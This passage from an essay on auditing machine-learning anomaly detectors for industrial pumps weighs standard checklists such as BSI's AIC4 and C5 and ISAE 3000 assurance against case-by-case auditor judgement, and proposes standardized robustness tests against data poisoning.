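Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) already has such a list, the *AI Cloud Service Compliance Criteria Catalogue (AIC4)* (2021). AIC4 sets a security baseline for AI services that use standard machine-learning methods and improve by learning from data, and BSI intends independent auditors to be able to assess it reliably. It covers areas including security and robustness, data quality and data management, according to BSI's *Criteria Catalogue for AI Cloud Services*. Because AIC4 was written for cloud services, it would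 suit a pump detector hosted by the supplier better than one that runs beside the pump.

People who prefer case-by-case judgement would point out that a ticked item can mean very little. A supplier could satisfy "tested against poisoning at 10% of the training data" with the kind of random noise that Ozbek and colleagues found almost harmless. Making the item more precise helps, but a precise list leaves out more. No general checklist would have included whether this utility's controller uses the bearing temperature, yet the auditor needed to know that to decide whether a test on recorded data was good enough. Attackers can also read a fixed list to find out what nobody tests.

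In practice the two approaches already overlap. The audit firm Rödl & Partner's service description, *BSI C5*, offers audits under ISAE 3000 against C5, BSI's more general catalogue for cloud computing. AIC4 adds criteria for machine learning to C5. The auditor takes the criteria from the catalogue and judges whether the evidence is sufficient. BSI's catalogue for AI in finance goes further. According to the consultancy iason, it starts with a questionnaire about the system and its risks, and uses the answers to tailor the evaluation. A version for industrial plants might ask whether the model retrains on live data, whether it shares sensors with a safety trip, and who can edit the labels.

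ISAE 3000 partly supports both sides. The IAASB warns that without suitable criteria any conclusion is open to individual interpretation, which supports the people who want a list. But the standard also leaves the amount of evidence to the auditor's judgement, and it doesn't count a job as assurance if the client simply agrees a set of procedures and receives the factual findings. A completed checklist with no conclusion is that sort of job, though it can still be useful to a buyer with the expertise to interpret it.

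It would be sensible to standardize the part of the testing that buyers need to compare and leave the rest open. Every supplier of pump detectors could run the same three attacks at the same budgets on the same public dataset, with a positive control for each attack, and publish the results in the same format. The auditor would judge separately whether the tests on the plant's own system covered its entry points and likely attackers. The standardized part should probably be larger where many plants run nearly the same product, as with the twenty utilities that use one detector, and smaller for a reactor or a dam, where hardly anything is standard.

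How much of the scope assessment to fix in a checklist depends partly on how consistent auditors are. An easy way to measure this would be to give ten auditors, working separately, a test report with three known gaps, like the invented one above. Case-by-case judgement would look fairly safe if nine of them found all three gaps, but the argument for a longer checklist would be much stronger if different auditors found different gaps.
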